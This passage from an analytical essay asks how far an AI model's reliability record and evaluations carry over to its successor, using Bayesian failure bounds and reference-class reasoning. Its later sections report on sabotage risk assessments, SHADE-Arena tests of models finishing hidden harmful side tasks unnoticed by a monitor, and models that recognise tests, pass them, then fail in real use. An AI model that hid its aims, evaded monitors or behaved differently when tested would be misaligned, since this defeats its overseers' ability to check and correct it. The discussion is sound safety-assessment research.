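Even experts can't say why an updated model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity." Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The new diagnosis may reflect an improvement or a fault, and the doctor can't tell which. Hatherley worries that a tired doctor will accept the new diagnosis, assuming that the latest version must be better.

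The usual tools for understanding AI models don't help much here. An explanation of the current model's output doesn't cover how the previous model reasoned, and a test showing improved overall accuracy doesn't establish which diagnosis is right for this patient. Hatherley considers several alternatives, all of which have drawbacks.

| Remedy | What users would get | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
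| Explanations that compare versions | A reason why two versions treated similar cases differently | They only approximate what the models do, and may make people overconfident |
| Update cards | A notice after each update about changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses | They are too general for many individual decisions, and hard to maintain if updates come every other day |
| Compatible updates | Fewer new errors where the old version was right | They tend to reduce gains in accuracy, and need an agreed right answer, which doctors lack for conditions such as sepsis |
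| Interpretable models | A model simple enough for users to follow its reasoning | They may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often |

Hatherley thinks interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until the other remedies improve. This is reasonable advice for a hospital choosing a system that scores patients' risk, but it is much harder to apply to large language models, which are very different from the small decision trees Hatherley gives as an example.

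Human experts can also change their minds without telling anyone why, but Hatherley argues that this is less of a problem because we can at least ask them, and because one expert affects far fewer decisions than a model used at many hospitals.

Telling users about every change would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, therefore propose a rule for when to tell them. The developer chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy and robustness, and records them when the system first goes into use (*m*(*t*₀)) and after each update (*m*(*t*ᵢ)). Users receive a notice if

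Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > *ε*,

where Δ is the distance between the two sets of measurements and *ε* is a threshold that suits the setting. The rule is for updates that stay within the limits of what a regulator or assessor has already approved. Because it compares each version with the original and not with the last one, a long series of small changes will eventually trigger a notice. This is a sensible protection against the kind of drift that Vaughan described at NASA.

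An imaginary hospital system illustrates the proposed rule. It advises staff whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months, the provider retrains it to suit new scanner software. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Under the rule, staff would see a short notice on the triage screen that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, and auditors would get a full record.

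The rule depends heavily on what the provider measures. If the provider tracks only overall accuracy, the measured distance stays small and staff hear nothing about elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that the right measurements and threshold vary from case to case, and they leave testing whether such notices help people rely on the system appropriately to future work. The fixed starting point may also cause trouble, because once a system has moved far enough from its original version, every later update, however trivial, will trigger a notice, and staff may learn to dismiss these notices.

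### When an old trial is evidence about a new model

The best way to find out how people and a model perform together is a randomised trial. For a medical model, researchers randomly assign some hospitals to use it and others to work without it, then compare patients' outcomes. Repeating the trial for every update would be slow and expensive. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out when an existing trial can be used to estimate a range for the effect of a model it did not test.

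For example, a trial might compare having no alerts with a system that gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. If the developer then wants to raise the threshold so that fewer patients trigger an alert, the trial already contains evidence on all the patients concerned, because it included high-risk patients with alerts and lower-risk patients without them. If the new version also performs better than the old one, the trial can provide a minimum for patients' average outcomes.

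Lowering the threshold, by contrast, means that some patients will trigger an alert although nobody with a similar score did so in the trial. The trial therefore can't rule out any survival rate for them, from none to all. Suppose that the new version gives the same output as the old one for 900 of 1,000 patients, that its measured performance is the same, and that the trial implies 810 of the 900 will survive. The other 100 would trigger an alert for the first time. Overall survival could be anywhere from 81%, if none of the 100 survive, to 91%, if they all do. Model B's power to change bank details is an extreme case of the same problem.

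These calculations have to allow for trust, because staff may ignore an alert from a model that often raises false alarms but act at once on the same alert from a reliable one. Chen and Oberst therefore let a patient's outcome depend on the model's overall performance as well as on its output for that patient. They assume that, for a given output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that when the model raises no alert, its performance makes no difference, and staff act as they would without it.

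The research on complacency gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Staff who trust an excellent system may follow a wrong alert that they would have questioned from a poor one. They may also look less closely at a patient because the system hasn't raised an alert. A trial can check for this if it includes at least two models of different quality. If patients for whom both models gave the same output did worse with the better model, the first assumption is false. If patients without an alert fared differently under the two models, the second is false. A trial can't prove that the assumptions hold for every future model, but the chance to test them is a good reason to include more than one version.

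Inherited trust is a further problem for this approach, in which only the current model's performance matters. If staff trust a model because of the one it replaced, two equally good successors could have different effects in hospitals with different experiences of earlier models. A trial in which every hospital was using such a system for the first time would not reveal this.

### Does trust spread between systems?

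Trust might also spread between products that share a name or a maker. The best evidence on how people generalise between AI systems concerns failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on mistakes in government services such as the allocation of benefits. People generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, apparently because they see AI systems as more alike than people are. So a scandal about one company's model could make people more suspicious of another's, and a serious failure by Model A might lead the clerks to check B's payments more carefully.

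Trust earned by a good record may not carry over in the same way. In the 2019 experiment that found people trust a system as a whole, participants watched all of the system's displays at once, whereas a successor arrives after its predecessor has gone. Neither result shows that people check a new product less when they know the brand.

None of these studies directly measured whether people check a successor less because its predecessor did well. The game with Marvin comes closest, since workers kept acting on what they had learned about the old version and lost money as a result. But the study measured their earnings, and it had no comparison group of people using the new version without having used the old one.

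The invoice company could run a more direct test. It could give Model B to all the clerks who had worked with A, tell a random half that B is A's successor, and present it to the rest as an unfamiliar product. It would then plant the same wrong payments in everyone's work, stop the money from going out, and count how many of these payments each group caught. If the clerks told that B succeeded A caught fewer, the difference would measure how much inherited trust had reduced their scrutiny.

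## How much does a predecessor's clean record prove about its successor?

Researchers who assess software for nuclear plants and self-driving vehicles have calculated how much a system's clean record proves about its replacement. The record alone proves surprisingly little, but it can be valuable evidence when combined with a modest number of tests of the replacement.

### What the record proves about Model A

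Suppose Model A has a probability *p* of failing seriously on each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes *n* of them without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so we can ask how high *p* would have to be for 30,000 clean tasks to be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/30,000 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 tasks. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the general version: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly −ln(*α*)/*n*. For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

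*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95%", in the classical sense used here, means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that A's failure rate is below 0.0001. Finding that probability takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution (how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the evidence came in) and updates it.

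The bound is also less reassuring than it seems, because at a rate of 0.0001, A would have about three serious failures in its next 30,000 tasks. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) cites an earlier result that if a clean run is the only evidence about a system, the system has only an even chance of running for as long again without a failure.

All of this assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. The invoice company has better grounds for that assumption than most, because its auditors checked every task. If they had checked only a random tenth of the invoices, the company would have 3,000 known successes, and the bound would be 0.001.

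Failure logs can also mislead assessors if they show when a system failed but not how. For example, a vehicle's safety monitor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should, and a log without enough detail doesn't distinguish between these errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

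The tasks also have to be independent and representative of future use. Salako and Muhammad describe independence as "only approximate, at best" for a system that makes a series of related decisions. If A's 30,000 invoices came from 300 suppliers who each sent 100 nearly identical ones, the record might provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, which would give a bound of 0.01. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the independence assumption by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

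### The not-worse claim

People usually carry A's record over to B by claiming, with a stated degree of confidence, that B fails no more often than A (a not-worse claim). Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what follows from such a claim in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Let *p* be A's failure probability, which we treat as known for now, and let *c* be the probability that B's failure probability is no higher than *p*.

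If B is no worse than A, it fails with a probability of at most *p*. If it is worse, nothing in the claim limits how much worse, so in the worst case it fails every time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an upper bound on B's expected failure probability:

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the company is 99% sure that B is no worse than A. With *p* = 0.0001, the bound is 0.000099 + 0.01, or about 0.0101. This is about a hundred times A's failure rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A longer record for A would hardly help, because the bound would still be 0.01 even if A never failed. To lower the bound to twice A's rate, the company would have to be about 99.99% sure that B is no worse.

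The company doesn't actually know A's failure rate, only that it is probably below 0.0001. If we treat the 95% bound as a 95% probability, the doubt about A adds to the doubt about B. The formula becomes 1 − (0.99 − 0.05)(1 − 0.0001), and the bound rises to about 0.06.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor may have to suppose that a model slightly worse than A might fail on every invoice, even though this seems absurd. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can really justify for a new system. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then looks for the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the worst answer. The result can therefore be too optimistic only if the stated beliefs are wrong.

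The method formalises a kind of reasoning that engineers already used. In the early 1990s, British experts disagreed about whether the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor would fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the argument at one stage seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. The paper shows that, without test results, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim.

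### What tests of Model B add

Tests of B change the picture quickly. Suppose the company runs B on *n* representative tasks and finds no failures. A model that failed every time would have failed the first of these tests, so the worst case has to be something milder. Littlewood and colleagues proved that it is now a choice between two failure rates. B has A's rate, *p*, with probability *c*, and some higher rate, *z*, with probability 1 − *c*. After *n* clean tests, B's expected failure probability is at most

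*S* = [*c*(1 − *p*)ⁿ*p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ*z*] ÷ [*c*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ].

For 100 clean tests, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Find the most damaging value of *z*. If B failed very often, it would almost certainly have failed a test, and if it failed very rarely, it would do little harm. The worst value satisfies *z* = (1 + *nS*)/(*n* + 1), which is usually a little above 1/*n*. Here it is about 0.01004.
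2. Work out how likely each version of B was to pass. At A's failure rate, B passes all 100 tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.990. At the higher rate it passes them with probability 0.365.
3. Multiply each probability of passing by the prior probability of that version. This gives 0.99 × 0.990 = 0.980 for the version that matches A and 0.01 × 0.365 = 0.00365 for the worse one.
4. Average the two failure rates using these weights. The result is (0.980 × 0.0001 + 0.00365 × 0.01004) ÷ 0.984, or about 0.000137.

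The table applies the same formula to other numbers of tests, and to a company that is only 50% sure that B is no worse than A. A's failure rate is 0.0001 throughout.

| Clean tests of B | Bound if 99% sure B is no worse | Bound if 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.000137 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 | 0.00038 |
| 10,000 | 0.000100 | 0.00013 |

A hundred clean tests of B cut the 99% bound by a factor of more than 70, because they nearly rule out the disastrous versions of B that made the bound so high. Another 900 cut it by only a quarter. The bound can never fall below A's own rate, because even if B is no worse than A, it may be exactly as bad, and no number of clean tests can rule that out. Testing B also makes uncertainty about A matter less. With the 5% doubt about A's rate included, 1,000 clean tests lower the bound from 0.06 to about 0.00012.

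Littlewood and colleagues got below A's rate by giving some probability to A having no faults at all. In one of their examples, the bound after 10,000 clean tests was 0.001 without this belief and 0.000037 for an assessor who thought A was 50% likely to be faultless. Bishop and colleagues think experts can plausibly hold such a belief about a very simple, formally verified system, but it isn't plausible for a large language model.

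Someone who knew nothing about A, and thought every failure rate for B equally likely, would expect a rate of about 0.001 after 1,000 clean tests. Being 99% sure that B is no worse than A makes that expected rate about ten times lower. A's record can therefore greatly reduce the testing B needs, but only if the 99% is justified.

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on this belief. For a simple bug fix, they suggest that 50% would be cautious, because programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. I doubt that 50% is always cautious for AI models, because nearly half of the score changes Fan and colleagues measured in small open models were for the worse. Those scores aren't rates of serious failure, but a developer that wants to claim 99% needs a better argument than the general expectation that new models improve.

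The method can also be too cautious to be useful. In another example from the same work, an assessor who was 90% sure of the not-worse claim needed 100,000 clean tests to claim a failure rate of 0.000114. A classical calculation that ignored the old system would have required about 40,000 tests to claim that rate with 99% confidence. The two failure-rate claims aren't quite the same, but the comparison shows how much extra testing a 10% doubt can require. Littlewood and colleagues accept that assessors may sometimes have to use more optimistic models, but recommend using the conservative one to check how much those models assume.

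### Why A's record is too optimistic a starting point

Suppose the company is certain that B is no worse than A. Littlewood and colleagues proved that the company can still be too optimistic if it treats B as exactly like A, using everything it believes about A's failure rate as the prior for B and then updating on B's tests.

Suppose there is an even chance that model A has a fault that makes it fail on 1% of tasks, and that otherwise it never fails. If A has the fault, its successor B has a milder form of it and fails on only 0.1% of tasks. If A doesn't, B never fails either. B is therefore never worse than A. The company runs 1,000 tests of B and finds no failures.

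| | Using A's prior for B | Using B's true prior |
|---|---|---|
| Possible failure rates, with equal odds | 0 or 0.01 | 0 or 0.001 |
| Expected rate before testing | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Chance that a faulty model passes 1,000 tests | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| Expected rate after 1,000 clean tests | 0.00000043 | 0.00027 |

Before testing, A's prior is the cautious choice because it makes B look ten times worse than it is. But a fault that causes failures on 1% of tasks would almost certainly show up in 1,000 tests, so someone using A's prior concludes from a clean run that B has no fault. B's actual fault is milder and has a 37% chance of going unnoticed, which makes the clean run much weaker evidence than it appears. The estimate from A's prior falls below the correct one at about 310 tests, and by 1,000 it is more than 600 times too low.

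These numbers exaggerate the usual effect. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, A's failure rate follows a smooth distribution with an average of about 0.001. After 100,000 clean tests of B, the worst-case failure rate for B, assuming it is no worse than A, is 0.000026. Using A's distribution directly gives about 0.000009, which is too low by a factor of about three. That difference could still matter to a company that planned its checks around the lower figure.

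The same thing could happen when a developer fixes a model's most frequent errors. The successor is better, but its remaining faults are harder to find, so the same number of clean tests should reassure people less than it would have for the predecessor.

### Models as products of one process

An assessor can treat A and B as products of the same development process instead of comparing them directly. Littlewood and Wright built a two-stage Bayesian model of this kind. They assume that a developer's process has an unknown quality, and that each product's failure rate is an independent draw from a distribution that depends on that quality. A clean record for one product is then evidence about the process, and so indirectly about the next product.

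They considered a developer whose three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without failing. Under most of the starting assumptions they tried, the chance that a fourth product would do the same was about 75%. If the fourth product had already handled 10 million demands without failing, its chance of doing so again was over 90%, even with no information about the earlier three. That chance is higher than the even chance mentioned earlier because their assumptions allow for many almost faultless products.

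Adding the records of the three earlier products to the fourth's own record still helped. In one case it raised the chance of another clean run from 96% to 99%, which cut the chance of failure by a factor of four. Littlewood and Wright note that this extra evidence costs a developer almost nothing. But they conclude that experience with earlier products improves confidence in a new one "only modestly", and they suggest using the model to curb experts' enthusiasm.

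They conjecture that the 75% reflects a general pattern, in which *k* predecessors with very long clean records give a new product a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of matching them. If so, a single predecessor gives an even chance. A longer record wouldn't improve that chance, because the main uncertainty is how much products from the same process differ, and people can learn that only from several products.

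Littlewood and colleagues later criticised the two-stage approach because it requires an assessor to state prior beliefs about the quality of the process as well as about individual products, and to show that the products are similar enough to compare, which is hard for software. The assumption of independent draws also fits AI models poorly, since a minor version is often the previous model with further training. B may therefore resemble A more closely than the two-stage model allows, but it may also share faults that nobody has found in A.

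### Can a changed system be "proven in use"?

Engineers call an argument from a system's record in service a proven-in-use argument. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such arguments only for an identical system used under identical conditions. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a railway standard that recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for the most critical equipment.

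These conditions suit AI models badly. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the compiled software has to be exactly the same and have a history of, for example, a year or more, which can stop developers from quickly improving a model by retraining it. Under such a rule, A's 30,000 tasks would not count as evidence for B. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, also call the information in the standard's annex on statistics "sparse and sometimes misleading".

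Salako and colleagues think the strict rule wastes evidence. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. They extended the claim that B is no worse than its predecessor to cover changes in where and how people use a system, and called the result "confidence in improvement". They also calculated the probability that B meets a required failure rate.

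In one example, a self-driving car moves from one city to another, and the developer wants to show that it will cause no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles there. The developer is 90% confident that the car meets a much stricter target in each city, and 95% confident that it is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one. Clean miles in the old city at first increase the developer's confidence about the new one. Strangely, after about 460 million miles, further clean miles reduce it.

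This result arises because the stated beliefs allow for a car that is superb in the old city but narrowly misses its target in the new one. As the clean record grows enormous, it becomes almost certain that the car is superb in the old city, and the worst-case calculation gives more and more weight to this odd combination. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes such a thing. They reply that an absurd worst case may mean the assessor has left some of their own knowledge out of the stated beliefs.

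Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed the paradox by assuming more. Under "unconditional improvement", the assessor has the same confidence, *c*, that B is no worse than A *whatever A's true failure rate turns out to be*. Suppose B must have a failure rate below *r*, and the assessor has some prior confidence that both systems meet a stricter target, *t*. As A's clean record grows without limit, the assessor's confidence that B meets the requirement approaches at least

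*c*(1 − *t*)ⁿ ÷ [*c*(1 − *t*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ],

where *n* is the number of clean tests of B.

With no tests of B, the guaranteed confidence in B is *c*, the company's confidence that B is no worse than A. If the company is 95% sure of this, even an unlimited clean record for A guarantees only 95% confidence in B. Tests of B can raise that figure. With a required rate of 0.001 and a stricter target of 0.0001, 1,000 clean tests of B raise it to 97.9%, and 3,000 raise it to 99.6%.

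It is reasonable to assume unconditional improvement when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, because the new system should then fail only in cases where the old one would have failed too. The same reasoning would apply to adding a payment filter to Model A without changing its weights. It doesn't apply to replacing A with a different model, B, because B can make mistakes that A never made. Removing the clerk's approval also takes away a safeguard, whereas adding a monitor provides one.

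The most recent of these studies, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), estimated how many new tests old evidence can replace. Its hypothetical example was a self-driving vehicle that had operated safely in winter and was moving to summer conditions, with 90% confidence that summer was no worse. 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. When the vehicle had also completed 200 clean summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter scenarios raised confidence that the failure rate was below 0.001 from 84.4% to 89.9%, and the benefit then levelled off.

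Counting part of the old record is more sensible than counting all or none of it. But the exchange rate depends on the chosen numbers, and the vehicle's software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A developer that both replaces the model and changes how people use it has less reason to expect even this rate.

### Where the mathematics stops helping

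A clean record is almost no evidence against very rare failures. If a predecessor had a fault that caused a catastrophe once in 10 million tasks, the chance of seeing one in 30,000 tasks would be only 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that catastrophes are no more frequent than that would take about 30 million clean tasks. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with the same confidence, that it causes no more than about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

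The same problem affects direct sampling of a language model's answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful answers are rare, a sample often contains none, so it can't show even that the model sometimes produces them. People have to search for rare failures deliberately, for example by attacking the model, and such a search doesn't give a representative failure rate for the formulas.

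The formulas also count failures regardless of severity. B could fail half as often as A and still lose more money, if A's errors affected small invoices and B's affected large ones. Showing that B fails no more often than A is therefore not enough for a company that cares about the damage.

The company can extend its trust in stages, unless even one failure would be an unacceptable catastrophe. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of a new type of aircraft. Test flights can't show that it will operate without failure for its entire service life, but regulators initially need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the first six months. If those aircraft fly without a failure, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. The company could likewise let B release only small payments at first, and raise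 the limit as B builds its own record.

A change in use can matter more than a change in the model. If A's clerks stopped four out of five wrong payments and the rest went out at a rate of 0.0001, then A was preparing wrong payments at a rate of 0.0005. Without the clerks, B could send five times as much money astray, even if it is just as accurate as A.

A's record provides even less evidence about tasks that A never did. Suppose 5% of B's tasks involve changing suppliers' bank details, which is new to B's role. Even if we knew that B's failure rate on everything else was at most 0.0001, the bound on its overall failure rate would be 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.05. After 1,000 clean tests of bank changes alone, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.003 for those tasks and about 0.00025 overall. Those tests would lower the overall bound far more than another 30,000 invoices processed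 by A.

Littlewood and colleagues cite a case of equipment reused unchanged in new conditions. Engineers put a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, in the mistaken belief that conditions there were no more demanding. Ariane 5's first flight failed in 1996.

Finally, the calculations assume that a bad model is as likely to fail in a test as in use. Suppose the company's 1% doubt is about a version of B that recognises tests, passes all of them and then fails in use. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound on B's expected failure probability rises from 0.0101 to 0.0111, because such a model is certain to pass, whereas an ordinary model with A's failure rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once. More tests of the same kind would raise the bound further. The company would need tests that B couldn't distinguish from real work, or some other way to find out how B behaves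 outside tests.

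## Which earlier models are a fair comparison for a new one?

The formulas for carrying A's record over to B require the probability that B fails no more often than A as an input. People usually estimate this probability from experience with models that seem similar to B. But B resembles different models in different ways, and the choice of comparison can determine the estimate.

### One model, many classes

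Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of earlier cases from which someone predicts a new one. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which each have a different death rate. An insurer has to choose one of these rates or combine them, but can't work out how from the rates alone.

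Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem also affects accounts of probability other than frequentism, including versions of the view that probability is a person's degree of belief. People often treat it as a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek holds that a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the chance that B fails" is incomplete until someone adds "given that B is a model of such a kind". He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to use when they have to act.

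Suppose Model B is more capable than Model A and is also its developer's first model trained by a new method. The table gives invented figures for three classes that B belongs to.

| Class | Models in it | Models that caused a serious loss in their first year | Implied chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models in B's family | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Models about as capable as B, from any developer | 40 | 4 | 10% |
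| First models trained by a new method | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The new model, B, is the only member of its narrowest class, which is models of this family, at this level of capability, trained for the first time by this method. To get any data, the company has to ignore at least one of these features, and it can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose which.

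The rates in the table differ partly because the samples are small. If the true rate of serious losses in B's family were 39%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in six models, so the family's clean record doesn't rule out a rate close to the 40% for new methods.

More data would help with some predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. The company makes thousands of predictions about invoices, so it can find out which kinds B gets wrong and adjust. But a developer releases perhaps a dozen models a year, and predicting whether B has a dangerous flaw that its relatives lacked is close to predicting a single case.

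B may need a different comparison for each kind of failure, and a sensible way to choose is by what would cause that failure. If the worry is that B will misread invoices, earlier models from its family are a good comparison, because related models tend to share training data and weaknesses. If the worry is that B can do more damage when it goes wrong, models with similar capabilities and permissions are a better guide. For unexpected aims or habits, models trained by the same method are the most relevant.

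### The continuity argument

Developers often choose a model's immediate predecessors as the reference class, and defend the choice with what can be called a continuity argument:

1. The predecessors were safe.
2. The successor differs little from them in the respects that affect safety.
3. Small differences in those respects bring small changes in risk.
4. So the successor is probably safe.

If someone is 95% sure of each of the three premises, their confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 85%, because the three 5% doubts could add up to 15%. There is also a serious objection to each premise.

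People can observe that nobody has caught a model doing serious harm, but not that the model is safe. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepts that a model with harmful aims could in principle hide them for many months after release, but argues that models are very unlikely to become that careful without less careful ones giving themselves away first. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) also estimated that its staff and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years searching for dangerous aims in Claude Sonnet 3.7.

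That reply is reasonable for a model's aims, but a clean record also depends on safeguards that may not be working. According to ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous content. Anyone who had cited those months as evidence that the safeguards worked would have been partly wrong.

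Whether a successor differs little from its predecessor depends on what people measure. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task while carrying out an ordinary one, without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. When the models could reason in a hidden scratchpad, Anthropic found that Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 16% of runs and its successor, Opus 4, in 26%. When the monitor could read their extended reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% and Opus 4 in none, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task. So whether Opus 4 was more dangerous than its predecessor depended on what the monitor could see.

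The natural reply is to test the successor in the respects that matter most and check that its results are close to the predecessor's. This is a good answer, but it means the argument still depends on new tests and can at best justify running fewer of them.

Small differences between models can also cause large differences in risk. Suppose a fraud requires 20 steps in a row to go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the fraud in 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 67%.

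Anthropic has some contrary evidence from deliberately training misaligned models. It reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models that pursued a harmful aim consistently or subtly. In one study, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. Most of these experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6. They also concern a model's aims, so they don't address the point about the 20 steps, which is about its abilities. And Anthropic accepts that tampering with the training data could substantially change a model's alignment even if its capabilities and training method stayed the same.

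### Claude Opus 4 and the models after it

The pilot report on Opus 4 is the first full example of a developer using this argument in a public risk assessment. It covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It based this judgment on Opus 4's limited abilities, lack of consistent dangerous goals, and similarity to earlier models, as well as on monitoring and security. It warned that weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially.

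The report used Opus 4's similarity to earlier models in several ways. One was to rule out the possibility that Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable. Earlier models had improved gradually, so pretending would have required a sudden jump from models that were really unreliable to one that was very reliable and could also fake unreliability. Another was to support Anthropic's tests. Sonnet 3.7 had behaved after release much as it had in testing, which suggested that the tests caught most ordinary problems.

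Anthropic also used Sonnet 3.7 to run or score some of the tests of Opus 4. It trusted Sonnet 3.7 to do this mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing its work, but partly because of its good record in use. That record therefore supported the conclusion in two ways, as evidence about similar models and as a reason to believe the test results. A hidden flaw in Sonnet 3.7 would weaken both.

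The report also has a scope-of-applicability clause, in which Anthropic lists 13 conditions for extending the conclusion to later models. Each condition has an example of what would put it in doubt, and the table shows five of them. The EU's safe reference models rely on a similar comparison.

| Condition | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, except after a small patch that used less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic expects to leave alignment unchanged |
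| The audit still works on more capable models | A gain in reasoning over Opus 4 equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 frontier |
| Tests can detect an ability to deceive | A new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on a sabotage test |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous covered model, or pre-training gains equal to five times the compute |
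| People can see what the model does | A risky use in which fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful sight of its behaviour |

These conditions are much better than a general appeal to similarity, because outsiders can argue about whether a model meets them. But the limit on training allows the kind of drift Vaughan described at NASA. It is relative to the *previous* covered model, so three successors in a row could each have four times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, and the last would have 64 times as much as Opus 4. The limit on reasoning would probably stop such a series, because it is always relative to Opus 4.

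Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 met the conditions, after a lighter audit that found no greater cause for concern. For six of the 13 conditions, it wrote that the release changed nothing. Most of those six concerned Anthropic's own security and staffing, or how governments and other companies used Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not qualify. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so the report's conclusion did not cover two of the company's newest models when it was published.

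METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that it would be low for any other model that met the conditions. But METR could not tell how much the conclusion depended on the continuity argument and how much on test results and early informal use. It asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what findings could overturn the conclusion.

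METR also wanted the public version to summarise how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had redacted this as commercially sensitive. The final version discloses that Anthropic gave its reviewers a rough estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in method), but omits the figure. METR accepted the redaction although it could not directly verify the estimate, so public readers have to take the claim that the models were similar largely on trust.

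A developer can be wrong about how it trained its own model. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on one model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

METR relied on trust earned by earlier models where the tests of Opus 4 were weakest. It thought Opus 4 could in theory reason about harmful aims without writing anything down, and that Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule this out. METR still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, citing experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

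### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

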